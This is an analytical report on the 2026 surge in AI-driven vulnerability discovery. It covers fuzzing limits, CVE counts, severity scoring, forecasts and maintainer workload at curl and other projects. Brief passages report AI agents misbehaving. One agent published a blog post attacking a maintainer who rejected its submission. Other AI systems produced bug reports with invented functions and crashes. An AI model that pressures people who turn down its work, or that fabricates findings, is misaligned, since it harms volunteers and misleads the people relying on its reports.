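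In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk explained why fuzzing levels off. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. With twice as many machines, the fuzzers found the same bugs in half the time. But each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, in some cases doubling it.

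The reason is that some flaws are far easier to trigger than others. If p is the chance that one random input triggers a particular flaw, the chance of finding that flaw within n inputs is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each random input has probability p of triggering a flaw, n inputs will almost certainly trigger it once n is several times larger than 1/p. Suppose one input in two triggers the easiest flaw, one in four the next, one in eight the next, and so on. A thousand inputs will then find about ten flaws, a million about twenty, and a billion about thirty. Each thousandfold increase in inputs adds about ten flaws.

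This limits how much cheap computing can do by itself. Lbath and colleagues expect the cost of finding a flaw to eventually fall by a factor of 4.7 a year. On this curve, running 4.7 times as many inputs for the same money finds only about two more flaws. Finding the easy flaws again becomes almost free, for attackers as well as defenders.

A better method can beat the curve for a while because it improves the odds of finding each flaw on each attempt. In the four-byte example, coverage guidance cut the number of tries from billions to about a thousand. A language model that reads the program can see which four bytes it checks for and write them on the first try. This probably explains why Claude Opus 4.6 could find more than 500 serious flaws in projects that had been running fuzzers for years, as RedMonk reports. It probably also explains why Mythos Preview then found more than ten times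 as many in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had.

But a language model also finds some flaws easily and others hardly ever, so repeated runs of one model on unchanged code should find fewer and fewer new flaws. The rate rises again only with a better model, a better way of organising the search, or new code. Whether flaws are sparse therefore depends partly on the search method. A model that understands what the code is supposed to do can still find many flaws in a program where a fuzzer finds almost none.

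### A stock of flaws with new ones flowing in

A small model shows what the surge could look like. Take a program with 1,000 undiscovered flaws, to which new code adds 100 a year. If people find 10% of the stock each year, they find 100, and the stock stays the same. Now better tools arrive, and people start finding half the stock each year:

found this year = fraction found × stock

stock next year = stock − found + flaws added by new code

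In the first year they find 500, and new code adds 100 to the 500 that remain. They find 300 in the second year and 200 in the third. Suppose also that the maintainers can fix 250 flaws a year. The table shows the number found each year and, in brackets, the number still waiting for a fix at the end of that year.

| Year | Limited supply | Vast supply | Gradually improving tools | Rapidly growing new code |
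|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 (250) | 500 (250) | 200 (0) | 500 (250) |
| 2 | 300 (300) | 498 (498) | 270 (20) | 300 (300) |
| 3 | 200 (250) | 496 (744) | 292 (62) | 225 (275) |
| 4 | 150 (150) | 494 (988) | 269 (81) | 225 (250) |
| 5 | 125 (25) | 492 (1,230) | 185 (16) | 281 (281) |
| 6 | 113 (0) | 490 (1,470) | 142 (0) | 394 (425) |

The limited-supply column shows the program just described. The vast-supply column starts with 100,000 flaws, of which people find 0.5% a year. The column for gradually improving tools starts with the same 1,000 flaws as the first, but the fraction found rises from 20% in the first year to 30%, 40% and then 50%. In the last column, people find half the existing flaws each year from the start, while the number of flaws that new code adds grows by half every year.

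After one year, discoveries look exactly the same whether the supply of flaws is limited or vast. In the second year, they fall by 40% if the supply is limited and hardly at all if it is vast. With a limited supply, the maintainers' queue peaks at the end of the second year, after discoveries have begun to fall, and disappears in the sixth. With a vast supply, the queue never peaks unless the maintainers learn to fix almost 500 flaws a year. If the tools improve gradually, the queue never exceeds 81 flaws, which supports releasing powerful tools in stages.

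In the long run, the number of flaws found each year settles at the number that new code adds. Better tools reduce the stock of undiscovered flaws, in this case from 1,000 to 200, but discoveries return to 100 a year. If programmers using AI doubled the inflow to 200, discoveries would settle at 200 and the stock at 400. If the inflow kept growing, as in the last column, the surge would die down and then return, and by the end of the sixth year the program would hold more undiscovered flaws than it started with.

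People find the easy flaws first, but the model assumes that every remaining flaw is equally easy to find. In real code, discoveries from any one generation of tools would therefore drop faster than in the table and leave more flaws behind. A fall in reports could mean either that the code is nearly clean or that the current tools have found what they can.

### Flaws added by AI-written code

The inflow of new flaws is hard to measure, and most of the evidence on AI's part in it is indirect. Georgia Tech's Vibe Security Radar, which traces published flaws back to AI coding tools, found more such flaws in March 2026 than in all of 2025, according to RedMonk. The true number is higher, because a tracker can count only flaws that leave some trace of the tool. But the growth doesn't show that AI writes worse code than people, since programmers were also using AI for much more of their code.

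In the summer of 2026, the Linux Foundation surveyed 308 people who work on security in companies and open source projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), a post by the head of a company that co-sponsored the survey, gives the main results. In 60% of the organisations and projects, AI tools had increased the number of outside components the code relied on, while 16% reported a decrease. Each component has its own flaws and needs years of updates. The survey also found that 58% said they were releasing code faster than their security reviewers could check it. These figures are respondents' estimates, but Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel, has described a similar trend. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt* quotes him in May 2026 as saying that the last two releases had about 20% more changes than usual.

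More code need not mean more flaws, because the tools that find old flaws can also check new code before it ships. In *Significant raise of reports*, on the news site LWN, rgmoore (2026) makes this point in reply to Tarreau, who suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them. If Tarreau is right, the kernel is clearing a long backlog. To keep it from building up again, rgmoore says developers should examine new code as closely as researchers now examine old code.

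### The age of newly found flaws

The ages of newly reported flaws give an earlier sign that few remain than the number of reports does. Stenberg proposed this test in *Approaching zero bugs?* (April 2026), reasoning that if tools can find nearly everything, they will soon have found all the old flaws, and only recent mistakes will be left to report. The age of newly reported flaws should then drop towards zero, and the number of bug fixes should fall too.

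The stock model gives the same result. A flaw survives for ten years on average when people find 10% of the stock each year, and for two years when they find half. After the rate rises, reported flaws are mostly old at first, because most of the stock is old, and then get younger as the stock shrinks. If the supply were vast, reported flaws would stay about as old as the code.

Stenberg plotted the average and median age of curl's vulnerabilities and found that neither had started to fall. The number of bug fixes had not dropped either. He concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs, but conceded that one project is weak evidence. His curves also react slowly, because they cover every vulnerability in curl's history. At the end of April curl had 188, eight of them newly reported. Even if all eight had only just been introduced into the code, they would have lowered the average age by only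 about 4%. A separate average for each year would show a change much sooner.

Lbath and colleagues looked at much more software. They counted newly reported flaws that were rated high or critical and at least ten years old, wherever they could date the release that introduced the flaw. From July to October 2026, people reported 6 to 11 times as many of these flaws per month as in 2025. The increase appeared in the Linux kernel, Windows, open source packages and other software with dated releases.

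But most of this increase came from the general rise in reports. The share of old flaws among all dated ones rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues could date most flaws in the kernel, but only 2% to 3% of those elsewhere. Their conclusion is the safest one: the records show no sign so far that flaws are running out. Old flaws were still a growing share of the total, and the monthly number of published vulnerabilities was still rising in October.

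curl's own count tells a similar story. In April Stenberg expected the project to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. By November it had confirmed 81, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The October release alone fixed 22, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, says the team brought it forward because one of them was rather significant.

Curl's serious flaws may also be getting harder to find. After reviewing the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported in November, the team accepted five, all of low severity, and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. But the team had been raising the bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so part of the drop in accepted vulnerabilities comes from the new definition. Such changes can distort any estimate of depletion based on vulnerability counts, because overwhelmed projects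 have good reason to stop counting trivial flaws.

### Predictions of when the surge ends

Most people who have made a forecast expect the surge to pass, though for different reasons. In 2014, Schneier thought that flaws were probably plentiful. In September 2026, after Microsoft had fixed a record 972 flaws in one month, he predicted in *Microsoft's Patching* that the numbers would keep rising as AI improves, then fall when it runs out of flaws to find. He said it was unknown how high they would go, or how soon and how fast they would fall. His two views are compatible if there were too many flaws for human searchers to run out, but few enough that machines will.

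In August, Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, posted a conceptual graph in which the surge rises and then falls. At the 2026 Linux maintainers summit, some developers also expected reports to subside once tools had swept the existing code. Lbath and colleagues point out that both forecasts assume flaws are sparse. That assumption is more reasonable for a single sweep with one generation of tools than for a succession of better ones. The kernel's history with syzbot also suggests that reports will settle well above zero.

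Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, wrote in October that things would "get a lot worse before they get better". Converge Digest's *Anthropic: The Defender Advantage* (2026) reports his June warning that advanced attack skills could reach open-weight models within seven to ten months. They arrived sooner, with the August release of GLM 5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. When strong tools spread faster, more people search for flaws at once, which makes the peak in discoveries higher and, if the supply of flaws is limited, earlier.

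Lbath and colleagues turned the three expectations into a scenario. Records that credit an AI system grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 14.8. In the scenario, this growth slows to a peak when the forecasters expect it, and the rate of discovery then halves every 10 to 24 months, as past experience with fuzzing and audits suggests. Two years after the peak, the rate would still be 19% to 50% of its maximum. Because the scenario takes the date of the peak from the forecasters, it cannot confirm that date. It adds the slow decline, which would leave maintainers with years of extra work even if the forecasters have the date right.

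The company Luta Security expects no such end. It calls the arrival of Mythos Preview "a permanent residency, not a limited run", because models improve every few months and the list of flaws grows with them. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, agrees that the surge will last at least as long as the models keep improving. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the Go programming language, says he has no idea what his profession will look like after that. He also quotes a reply from Avery Pennarun, who thinks the surge has to settle eventually and that the "only stable outcome" is for developers to release fewer flaws, after which finding one becomes hard again.

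Pennarun's outcome is the long-run level in the stock model when the inflow is smaller. It depends on developers running the same tools on new code before release, and the Linux Foundation's survey suggests that many are doing the opposite. Torvalds called AI-found bugs "short-term pain" with long-term benefits. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, one part of the kernel had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports by November. A shrinking queue would begin this way, but one part of an unusually well-staffed project is weak evidence about other software.

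Stenberg was sure in April that curl was not close to zero bugs. He wrote that he didn't know when it would be and that he would keep fixing them. He passes on a suggestion that AI may follow the pattern of fuzzing, with the number of new flaws it finds leveling off within a few years. If it does, reports of ten-year-old flaws should fall before total reports do, and this will probably show first in the most heavily searched projects, such as curl, Firefox and the Linux kernel.

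## Counting published flaws

Most evidence on whether flaws are running out comes from counts of records in the CVE catalogue. Issuers published more than twice as many records in the first ten months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Some of the new records describe newly found flaws, and others describe flaws that people had known about for years.

### How a flaw gets a record

MITRE, an American non-profit, started the catalogue in 1999 and still runs it. When someone reports a flaw in software that an issuer covers, the issuer reserves a number for it. Once the flaw is public, the issuer publishes a record with a short description, the affected versions and links to notices. The issuer can also add a severity score, the type of mistake and the finder's name, but many leave some of these out.

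Some software has no issuer of its own. The security company VulnCheck acts as an issuer of last resort, numbering flaws that no other issuer has claimed (Gamblin, 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*).

The US government pays MITRE to run the catalogue, and in April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it by eleven months. Issuers have kept publishing since the extension ended in March 2026, but the world's main list of flaws still relies heavily on US government funding.

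CVE records correspond only roughly to flaws. The security company Flashpoint keeps a rival catalogue, VulnDB, which includes everything in the CVE catalogue. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) reports that VulnDB tracked 44,146 vulnerabilities in 2025, when issuers published 48,175 CVE records. By VulnDB's standards, at least 4,000 of those records did not describe distinct vulnerabilities. VulnDB also lists more than 116,000 flaws that have no CVE number.

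### Jumps that came from paperwork

The yearly count more than doubled between 2016 and 2017, from about 6,500 records to about 14,700. MITRE had been writing many of the records itself and had fallen behind, so it let more organisations issue them. FIRST, an international association of security teams that forecasts the yearly count, treats 2017 and 2018 as a break in the series (FIRST, 2026). The number of issuers has since grown from 26 to more than 500, according to a CISA official on FIRST's podcast.

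The developers of the Linux kernel became an issuer in February 2024. They give a number to nearly every bug fix, because almost any bug in the kernel might affect security. The security company Trend Micro (2026) counts more than 5,800 kernel records, including some for bugs with no demonstrated effect on security. This policy contributed to a rise in new records across the whole catalogue, from about 29,000 in 2023 to about 40,000 in 2024.

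Neither jump is strong evidence of how many flaws programmers were making or researchers were finding. A rise is better evidence of new discoveries when it comes from issuers that already existed, haven't changed their rules and are reporting flaws in their own software.

### The national database stops describing every record

Scanners match flaws to installed software using product lists that the US National Vulnerability Database adds to CVE records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, aimed to add a product list and a severity score to every record until 15 April 2026, when it dropped that goal (NIST, 2026).

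NIST blamed a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts described nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, telling a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there".

The database still lists every record, but analysts now start with three groups. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, these are flaws in CISA's known-exploited catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, and in software that a presidential order defines as critical. NIST aims to describe the first group within one working day. It labels flaws outside the three groups "lowest priority" and sets no date for describing them.

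NIST made three other changes:

- It no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the issuer has supplied one.
- It checks an edited record again only if it knows that the edit materially affects its own description.
- It shelved the backlog that had been growing since early 2024, by moving every undescribed record from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category.

At their 2025 pace of 3,500 records a month, NIST's analysts would need almost five months to describe the records published in October 2026 alone. A scanner that relies only on the national database can miss a flaw if its record has no product list. Anyone can email NIST to ask for a particular record to be described. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that a CVE number keeps its value however many there are, because everyone still uses the same name for the same flaw. But as the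 number of records grows, analysts can give each one less attention.

### The surge of 2026

Issuers published 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. At October's pace, the 2026 total would have passed 100,000 before 20 November and would end the year near 124,000.

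In the spring, much of the growth was paperwork. Gamblin compared the first four months of 2025 and 2026, issuer by issuer:

| Issuer | January to April 2025 | January to April 2026 | Gamblin's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | A larger team, and numbers for old notices that had none |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | More reports from its community |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | Flaws that no other issuer had claimed |
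| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 | Steady growth |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | More frequent publication |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | Partly AI, through its work with Anthropic |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | Other issuers taking over its work |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | Fewer records for WordPress plug-ins |

GitHub, which hosts many open source projects, accounted for more than half of the total growth. It had long published security notices without CVE numbers, and in 2026 it was adding them. VulnCheck was also writing up old flaws. NIST's check of VulnCheck's scoring, *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 06/13/2026* (2026), includes a VulnCheck record with a CVE number from 2019. Gamblin concluded that the catalogue was covering more of the existing flaws, and expected growth to level off once GitHub had worked through its old notices.

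VulnDB's figures support this for the first half of the year. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 21,667 vulnerabilities from January to June, 8% more than in the comparison period. Trend Micro reports that CVE records for the same half-year were up nearly 50% on 2025. VulnDB already listed many flaws without CVE numbers, so a late CVE record for one of them would not raise its count.

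Paperwork is a much weaker explanation for the rise after June. Lbath and colleagues find that the rise over the ten months extended to every type of vulnerability and to about two thirds of the largest issuers. GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft together supplied two thirds of the rise. Oracle, Chrome and Microsoft write mainly about their own products, so they are unlikely to have been converting other people's old notices.

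Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number never grew by more than a factor of 1.3 in a year. Records from outsiders, such as researchers and bounty programmes, grew only by a factor of 1.6, although they had been growing faster than vendors' records since 2022. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far, because they already had access to their code and only the tools changed.

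The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Lbath and colleagues count an issuer as an outsider only if the CVE programme does not list it as a vendor, open source project, hosted service or consortium. A hosting service like GitHub would therefore count as an owner, even though most of its records are about other people's projects. Some of the 2.8-fold rise would then come from GitHub publishing records for those projects. The growth at Oracle, Microsoft and Chrome is better evidence that owners are finding more flaws in their own code.

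### How much of the surge is due to AI

Very few records are attributed to AI. Lbath and colleagues looked for records whose credits, or a list published by an AI lab or vendor, named an AI system or its operator as the finder. They found 268 for 2025 and 2,290 for January to October 2026. In every quarter of 2026, these made up 2.4% to 2.8% of all records. Even if all 2,290 were extra discoveries, they would account for less than 5% of the rise of about 50,000 records.

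The true AI share is higher because more than half of the 2026 records name no finder, and few of the others name a tool. A vendor that runs a model on its own code may publish a flaw it finds without crediting anyone. Among records that name a finder, the AI share could be as high as 6%.

One record can also cover many flaws. Mozilla published 176 records in the first four months of the year, but it fixed 271 Mythos Preview findings in April's Firefox 150 alone, so many of those findings must have shared a record or gone without one.

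The AI share also stayed almost flat through 2026 while the monthly total nearly quadrupled. If AI caused most of the increase and issuers credited it consistently, the share should have risen. Either issuers became less likely to mention AI as it became an ordinary tool, or other causes grew just as fast.

Several people have proposed other causes. Lbath and colleagues cite an October 2026 post by Michael Catanzaro, a developer of the GNOME desktop for Linux, as an example of the view that AI is only part of the explanation. According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), FIRST's June update lists AI first, but also issuers clearing their backlogs, the growth of GitHub's notices and the amount of new software. Trend Micro adds that AI coding tools are producing more code, and therefore more mistakes.

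These causes explain the spring rise better than the autumn one. Backlogs and new issuers can explain a jump at GitHub or VulnCheck, but they can't easily explain why Oracle, Microsoft and Chrome all published far more flaws in their own products in the same year. AI is probably the main cause of the later rise, but nobody can yet quantify its share, and Lbath and colleagues leave the question open.

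### Whether the new flaws are more severe

Two claims about the severity of published flaws seem to contradict each other. Lbath and colleagues report that the share of records rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Trend Micro reports that the share rated critical fell from about 13% in 2024 to 7% in 2025, and expects it to keep falling.

The claims use different thresholds and cover different years. On the 0-to-10 scale, "high" starts at 7 and "critical" at 9. Lbath and colleagues count everything from 7 upwards, while Trend Micro's figures, from an analysis by the security company Zafran, cover only the critical class and end before the surge began. Other published counts help to compare them:

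| What the share measures | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 | July to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or higher, same issuers throughout (Lbath and colleagues) | 38% | 42% | 46% | | 57% |
| 9 or higher (Zafran) | | 13% | 7% | | |
| 9 or higher (Gamblin) | | | 8% | | |
| 9 or higher (AhnLab) | | | | 10% | |

Gamblin's 2025 figure comes from The Stack, a technology news site, which reports that 3,984 of 48,185 records were critical. The figure for early 2026 comes from the *Q1 2026 Vulnerability Trends Report* (2026) by AhnLab, a South Korean security company, and does not support Trend Micro's expectation of a further fall. The critical share could well have fallen between 2024 and 2025 while the combined share rose, if the number of flaws in the high class grew fast enough.

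Part of the halving may also come from missing scores. Zafran used the US national database and found that NIST had fully analysed only about 28% of the records published in 2025. If 13% of all flaws were critical but only half the records had scores, dividing the number scored critical by all records would give 6.5%. Trend Micro doesn't explain how Zafran handled unscored records. The 28% is compatible with NIST's own total of nearly 42,000 analysed records only if about two thirds of that work in 2025 was on older records.

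Scores also depend on who assigns them. Lbath and colleagues use the issuer's own score if there is one, then CISA's, then NIST's. NIST regularly samples 40 records from each issuer and compares eight values in each record with its own judgment. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 02/21/2026* (2026), 220 of VulDB's 320 values (68.8%) matched. In the June check, 270 of VulnCheck's 320 values (84.4%) matched.

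On one record, VulDB rated the damage to the secrecy and integrity of data as low, and NIST rated both as high. For an attack that needs only an ordinary account and a network connection, a flaw scores 6.3 if every type of damage is rated low and 8.8 if every type is rated high, so this judgment alone can move it from medium to high severity. NIST sometimes gives the less severe rating. On another record, VulnCheck assumed that an attacker on the machine would need no privileges, and NIST chose a less severe value because such an attacker normally needs some.

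Lbath and colleagues found that severity still rises when they compare the same issuers or the same types of flaw, so a changing mix of records doesn't explain the rise. They can't rule out that issuers have started scoring their own flaws more harshly, and NIST has cut back its scoring, which leaves fewer independent scores to check against. Records that credit AI had about the same share of severe flaws as other records from the same issuers.

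The combined share is a better guide to the workload because it covers the surge. If 56% also holds for unscored records, issuers published about 9,500 high or critical flaws in October 2026, compared with about 1,850 in an average month of 2025.

### What the forecasters missed

FIRST predicted 41,000 to 50,000 vulnerability records for 2025, according to BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025), and the year ended with about 48,200, within that range.

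For 2026, FIRST switched to a model designed to show the full range of possible outcomes. In February it forecast a median of 59,427 records, with higher and lower totals equally likely. It gave a 90% chance that the total would fall between 30,012 and 117,673. The upper end was further from the median because FIRST considered a large overshoot more likely than a large undershoot, and it described totals of 70,000 to 100,000 as realistic.

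In June FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000, about 11% above the February median. The figure was about 68,000 in an accompanying blog post. FIRST also announced that publications were running 46% above February's forecast, but it was comparing them with a separate month-by-month model that totaled only 43,757 for the year. Issuers had published 20,293 records by the end of April, a pace that would have brought the year's total to about 61,000, close to the February median.

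Gamblin, who co-wrote the June update, published the monthly figures behind it in May:

| Period | Monthly model, February | Revised model, May | Published records |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 3,564 | | 5,660 |
| October 2026 | 3,790 | 5,784 | 16,949 |
| January to October | about 36,400 | about 53,900 | 89,749 |
| Whole year | 43,757 | 65,632 | about 124,000 at October's pace |

The total had passed 72,000 by the end of September, well above both June figures. October's count was nearly three times the revised model's prediction for the month.

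The revised model used exponential smoothing, which forecasts mainly from the most recent months and works well while change is gradual. Gamblin's daily counts ran from 2020 to the end of April 2026, so they included only a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The model therefore projected the spring's level forward, at 5,300 to 6,200 records in each remaining month.

Gamblin warned that the forecast assumed conditions would stay the same. He named two risks, that GitHub would finish working through its old notices and that VulnCheck's growth would stall, and either would have made the forecast too high. He did not name the bigger risk, that vendors would start finding far more flaws in their own products. Past publication dates contained almost no information about that.

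The wide February interval held up better than the more precise June figure. In June FIRST defended the interval by saying that a forecast should include unlikely but realistic outcomes, but 2026 may still end outside it. The total will stay below the upper limit of 117,673 only if issuers publish fewer than 14,000 records a month in November and December, 18% below October's level. An interval from 30,000 to 118,000 is also hard to plan around, since a security team can't sensibly hire for both ends.

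FIRST's February outlook put the median for 2027 at 51,018 records. At October's pace, issuers would publish that many in about three months.

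## Sorting the reports that reach maintainers

A flaw gets a CVE record only after someone decides it is real. For open source software, that is usually a maintainer, who must also read the reports that turn out to be wrong, trivial or already known. Stenberg has published figures on sorting reports at curl for years, and they are a good test of the forecast that maintainers will receive more reports than they can handle.

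### curl's two floods

In 2025 curl's problem was reports that AI models had made up, which maintainers call "slop". In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a talk from October, Stenberg (2026) examined one that cited a nonexistent function and described a debugging session and a crash that never happened. He estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, and some of the rest took a long time to debunk.

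curl stopped paying bounties on 1 February 2026, to remove the reward for sending junk, and left HackerOne for GitHub's reporting channel. That channel was not good enough, so the project went back to HackerOne in March, still without payments. The junk had stopped, but the number of reports had not. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the new rate at about double that of 2025, which was already more than double that of earlier years. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as many as before AI, and far more of the others described real bugs.

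By mid-April curl was getting a report every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. The week before, seven reports had produced one confirmed vulnerability, and several recent ones had amounted to complaints about unclear documentation (Stenberg, *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*). In early June curl was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, counted thirteen vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, a record for the project.

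Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that handling a report involves verifying the claim, judging its importance, writing a patch, working out when the mistake entered the code, writing the public notice, and corresponding with the finder and the rest of the team. He was spending almost all his days on this work, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours.

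The curl team then closed the reporting form from 1 July to 3 August. Stenberg also announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the next release would come two weeks late, to leave time for whatever had piled up. One report reached him by email during the break, and he ignored it. He says in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers felt relief within days and went back to reviewing code changes they had neglected.

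After reopening, the curl team published a release on 2 September with ten vulnerability notices, and had to stop assessing new reports for a few days to finish it properly. Three days later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* described an "extensive queue" of reports, most of them from the security company Aisle. In October the team brought forward a release with 22 fixes because of a flaw it rated high severity, a level that Stenberg says only two other curl flaws had reached since 2021. The break may have delayed July's reports until autumn, or Aisle may have started a large search around then, and curl's totals fit either explanation.

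Stenberg said in his October talk that curl was still receiving a flood of security reports. Few were slop, but many were duplicates because several people run the same tools. He called the typical report polished and technically correct, but "often wrong about security". curl saw no similar rise in ordinary bug reports or proposed code changes.

### Projects with a different experience

In April Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether other projects were seeing the same thing, and people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Python, Django and the Linux kernel, said yes. He called the poll unscientific, and people overwhelmed by reports are more likely to answer it. But Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, also finds that researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel at record scale.

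The mix of reports differed from project to project. At about the time curl stopped receiving slop, maintainers elsewhere told Axios they were swamped by AI-written reports with errors and missing details. An open source agent called OpenClaw let almost anyone send out an AI system to find and report bugs unsupervised, and many of the people behind these reports could not answer questions about them. When Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected an agent's submission, the agent published a blog post accusing him of "ego and insecurity", then apologised the next day.

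Many small projects had seen little increase in reports. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects were now getting hundreds at a time, but most of these were well known and had more people to handle the reports.

Some evidence against overload comes from Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which pass maintainers' fixes on to users. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that their median time to ship a fix for flaws found under Anthropic's Project Glasswing stayed at one day. This covers only flaws that had already been fixed and made public, so it leaves out reports still sitting in a maintainer's inbox. Chrome, where Google pays people to handle reports, is a better counterexample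 because its figures start when an outsider files the report. Its median time to a fix was 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026, and Lbath and colleagues found that reports crediting an AI system took only 16 to 26 days.

### When a queue grows without limit

Robinson estimates that a maintainer spends two to eight unbudgeted hours on each report. In April, curl received one report every 20 hours, or 8.4 a week, so handling them took 17 to 67 hours a week by that estimate.

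The total depends on what the reports turn out to be. Suppose a real vulnerability takes eight hours, including the patch and the public notice. A mere bug takes four, because someone has to work out that no attacker could use it, and a duplicate takes one. Then:

weekly hours = reports × (8 × share that are vulnerabilities + 4 × share that are bugs + 1 × share that are duplicates)

| Reports in a week | Hours a week | Hours per confirmed vulnerability |
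|---|---|---|
| 8.4, all vulnerabilities | 67 | 8 |
| 8.4, of which 16% are vulnerabilities and the rest bugs | 39 | 29 |
| 8.4, of which 16% are vulnerabilities, 54% bugs and 30% duplicates | 31 | 23 |
| 12, made up of the 8.4 in the second row and 3.6 duplicates | 43 | 32 |

In the second row, bugs take up 28 of the 39 hours. Fixing them improves the program, but they arrive through a channel where maintainers treat every report as urgent until someone shows that it isn't. Duplicates save time when they replace other reports, but they add work when they come on top of them, as happens when more people start searching. Slow fixes also lead to more duplicates, because others can still find a flaw until it is fixed. If 5% of waiting flaws are reported again each week, a queue of 20 produces one duplicate a week and a queue of 200 produces ten.

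The queue grows without limit when the weekly hours exceed the time people have. A project that needs 39 hours and has 30 falls behind by about two reports a week and has a backlog of 100 after a year. Having just enough time isn't comfortable either, because reports arrive in bunches. In the simplest model of a queue, in which one person handles reports that arrive at random, the average number of reports in hand is:

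ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the hours of work arriving divided by the hours available to do it. With 39 hours of work and 50 hours available, the average is between three and four reports. With the same work and only 41 hours available, it is almost 20.

Searching for flaws costs very little compared with reviewing the findings. In a talk, Stenberg quoted an example from the company Contrast Security, in which scanning a business application of 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes.

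### How many reports end in a fix

Lbath and colleagues compared what happened to reports sent in different ways. Projects that use Google's OSS-Fuzz set up the fuzzer themselves and receive the results as part of their normal work. Google's Project Zero researchers and the AI systems Big Sleep and FuzzingBrain send outside maintainers a few selected reports. The other sources in the comparison send reports in bulk.

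| Route | Reported | Fixed | Share | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% | Within 90 days |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% | By February 2022 |
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% | By October 2026 |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% | By February 2026 |
| syzbot, 2019 to 2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% | Within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% | By November 2026 |
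| Anthropic, checked by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% | By November 2026 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% | By November 2026 |
| XBOW, through HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% | By June 2025 |

Lbath and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that small, careful batches get fixed and large ones don't, because the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot mostly report bugs, many of which no attacker could use. Maintainers had at least a few months to fix the flaws Project Zero reported, while many of Anthropic's reports were only weeks old. Big Sleep's 94% may be partly due to Google's choice of which flaws to report.

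syzbot's result is the most useful for judging the effect of AI, because it predates language models. Its reports come from a machine that shows exactly how to trigger each bug, and kernel developers still left three quarters of them unfixed after 90 days. Maintainers were ignoring most bulk reports long before AI could write them.

### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the security flaws its models have found in open source projects, with a ledger of individual findings. Coopersmith (2026) copied the first figures to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and noted that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public. Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

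| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Over those 23 weeks, Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week and maintainers released about 23 fixes a week. The number of reported flaws without a fix rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports by November, leaving more than a quarter without a reply.

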